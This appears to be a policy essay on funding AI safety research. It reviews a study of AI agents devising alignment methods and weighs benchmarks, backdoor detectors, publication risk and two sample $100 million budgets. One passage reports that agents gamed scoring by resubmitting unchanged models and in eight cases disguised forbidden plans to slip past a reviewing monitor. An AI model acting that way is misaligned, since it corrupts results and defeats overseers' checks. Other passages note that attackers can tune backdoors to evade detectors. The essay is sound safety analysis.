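For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a literature survey, proposed a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model (roughly two to seven billion parameters) for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents could read one another's results before trying again. They could not use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. The evaluators disqualified any method that made the model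 significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score).

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. This mean falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them.

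According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while they paid people $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, excluding processor rental, which is less than one person's pay for an eight-hour day.

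The comparison favors the agents, because people could not test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. One of Anthropic's charts shows the agents closing 85% of the gap on deception and people closing 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one, which implies that the best human method closed roughly two-thirds of the gap. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

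In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but Sonnet was optimising for that audit, while Anthropic had wider aims when training its version. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

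The agents sometimes cheated. A monitoring program flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed it. The reported results exclude all flagged methods, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to evade detection.

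### What automation does to the order

These agents' methods didn't generalise when they had only one benchmark to optimise, and Chen and colleagues note that an agent without any benchmark has nothing to work towards. Automated research therefore strengthens the case for measurement. A good collection of models with planted backdoors has always been useful to a few human teams, but it would be much more useful if agents could test hundreds of detectors on it.

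A bad benchmark would also do more damage if agents were developing the defences. People who tested their defences on old attacks produced many defences that failed, and agents could produce them far faster. The study's jailbreak tests used a few kinds of prepared attack, and its audits were conversations of up to five turns. Both are much weaker tests than an attack by someone who knows the defence and has days to break it.

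*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, explains why this could be hard to notice. It distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can check the answer, from fuzzy ones, where they may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are also hard to supervise, because human judgement of them is systematically wrong. Training on human approval would then leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents built from the same model would also tend to make the same mistakes, so ten agreeing studies could provide little more evidence than one. The paper makes an argument about future superintelligent systems and reports no experiment, but the argument applies quite directly to an assurance case in which one AI model produced most of the evidence.

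Each of the three candidates contains both kinds of task:

| Candidate | Crisp task | Fuzzy task |
|---|---|---|
| Security measurement | Checking whether an attack changed a drug order | Judging whether the attackers were good enough |
| Formal verification | Checking a proof | Deciding whether the specification describes safe dosing |
| Detection of hidden behaviour | Finding a backdoor that evaluators planted | Judging whether real backdoors resemble planted ones |

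Agents could soon make the crisp tasks much cheaper, but people will probably have to do the fuzzy ones for longer. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* makes a related distinction between automating a process that people designed and automating research itself, and expresses much more doubt about the second. Anthropic's agents fell somewhere in between, since they invented methods but people chose the goals and the tests.

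### Waiting for cheaper research

If agents keep improving, a project that costs $10 million today may cost far less in two years. A funder could reasonably wait.

Suppose that 40% of the $10 million pays for programming and experiments that agents can take over, and that the cost of this part halves each year. (These figures are the author's own.) Waiting a year would save $2 million, so it makes sense only if having the results a year earlier is worth less than $2 million. If the share were 90%, waiting would save $4.5 million.

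Waiting makes the most sense for projects that are mainly code, such as a faster verifier or another interpretability tool. It makes little sense for training people, negotiating access, or running an 18-month hospital trial, which will still take 18 months if it starts later. Research also will not get cheaper by itself in areas where nobody has built the tests that AI agents need.

As defensive research gets cheaper, so does attackers' research. A hospital that waits two years for a cheaper defence will face cheaper attacks during those years. Waiting can still be justified, but only if the saving is large. A funder could pay for tests, data and access now, and keep some money back for the tools later.

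### People, computing power and permission

Grants can fund new work only if there are researchers available to hire. Over five years, $100 million would pay for 80 researchers at $250,000 each per year. IAPS found 515 researchers across 105 areas to invite to its survey. There are certainly others, but 80 new specialists in a few of those areas would be hard to find, and some of the money would only move people from one useful project to another.

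Experts in both machine learning and practical security are the hardest to find. The Paris Peace Forum reports that large laboratories attract them with better pay and computing resources, while grants and journals reward researchers who stay in one discipline. Doctoral programmes take years to ease the shortage, so hiring cryptographers and safety engineers from neighbouring fields would be quicker. Funders should also keep their application process short, because when few applications succeed, the effort applicants put into competing can be worth almost as much as the grants.

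Renting processors is easier than training new experts. Most of Anthropic's experiments trained each small model for half an hour, which a university could afford. Tests on the largest models need far more computing power, and the Paris Peace Forum notes that little public computing is set up for this purpose. DARPA's AI Forge programme is meant to supply it, and should soon show how much difference that makes.

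Some experiments need a developer's permission, which is hard to secure with grant money. Anthropic has published the code for its study, so outsiders can repeat the experiments on open models, but they need Anthropic's permission to repeat the one on the early version of Opus 4.8. A funder could withhold most of a grant until the developer has signed an access agreement. Otherwise, the researchers may spend their first year waiting for a reply.

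### When publication helps attackers

Attackers could use a published attack on a vendor's model against every hospital that bought the model. When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they often tell the developer first and publish after a fixed delay, commonly about 90 days. This works less well for machine learning models because some of their flaws have no fix.

The risk of publishing differs between the candidates. A measurement of security can be useful without the attacks behind it, so evaluators could publish the method and scores and keep the working attacks private. Proofs are mostly safe to publish, but a verifier that fails to prove a property may return an input that breaks the model, which is an attack. Detectors are the most awkward case because an attacker who can run a detector can adjust a backdoor until the detector misses it. Evaluators could keep a few detectors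 secret, but then nobody outside could check how good they were.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. The US National Security Agency, for instance, shares the results of its classified tests only as it sees fit. If governments treated flaws in models the same way, a hospital might never learn that its own model was easy to fool. Developers could also keep merely embarrassing results secret by calling them dangerous.

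Secrecy may not protect anyone for long, either. According to the Paris Peace Forum, Anthropic's Claude Mythos found more than a thousand serious vulnerabilities in widely used software in under a month, some of which had gone unnoticed for over 20 years. Flaws in models may be harder to find than these flaws in ordinary programs, but an attacker with a similar tool might not need the published paper. A sensible default would be to publish everything except working attacks, and to give the vendor a fixed deadline after which researchers may describe the flaw in general terms. Someone other than the vendor should decide on exceptions.

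### Two ways to spend $100 million

Suppose one funder puts measurement first because other work depends on it, and another puts slow work first. Each has $100 million for five years. The amounts below, in millions of dollars, are the author's illustration and don't come from any agency or survey. The last column gives the smaller of the two amounts, since both funders would spend at least that much.

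| Work | Measurement first | Slow work first | Common to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test facility, with planted backdoors and unpublished attacks | 35 | 20 | 20 |
| Separate audits of the same models, and a register of later attacks | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Secure access to closed models | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Training people | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Methods for finding hidden behaviour | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Verified software that confines models | 5 | 10 | 5 |
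| Specifications for drug dosing, power grids and similar uses | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Speculative work on proofs about large models | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Reserve, held until the third year | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** | **70** |

The two funders agree on how to spend $70 million. Both pay for the test facility because detectors and defences depend on it and it takes years to build and staff. Both pay for access because much of the other work would stall without it. They also spend equal amounts on finding hidden behaviour, which needs both better tests and new ideas.

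The largest single difference is the test facility, on which the first funder would spend $15 million more. The second would spend $20 million more on specifications and training, because both take a long time. The first would rather keep a reserve to spend on whatever the tests show is working, partly because research may get cheaper. Neither would fund specialised hardware, because a single secure chip could use up the whole budget and developers have their own reasons to protect their weights.

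Different amounts would change the overlap. A funder who thought access to closed models unlikely, for example, would want a smaller facility that tested only open ones. Both funders could commit the $70 million at the start and decide on the other $30 million after the first audits show whether separate teams reach similar results. The drawback for the second funder is that waiting would mostly delay training and specifications, and extra money in the third year couldn't make up all the lost time.
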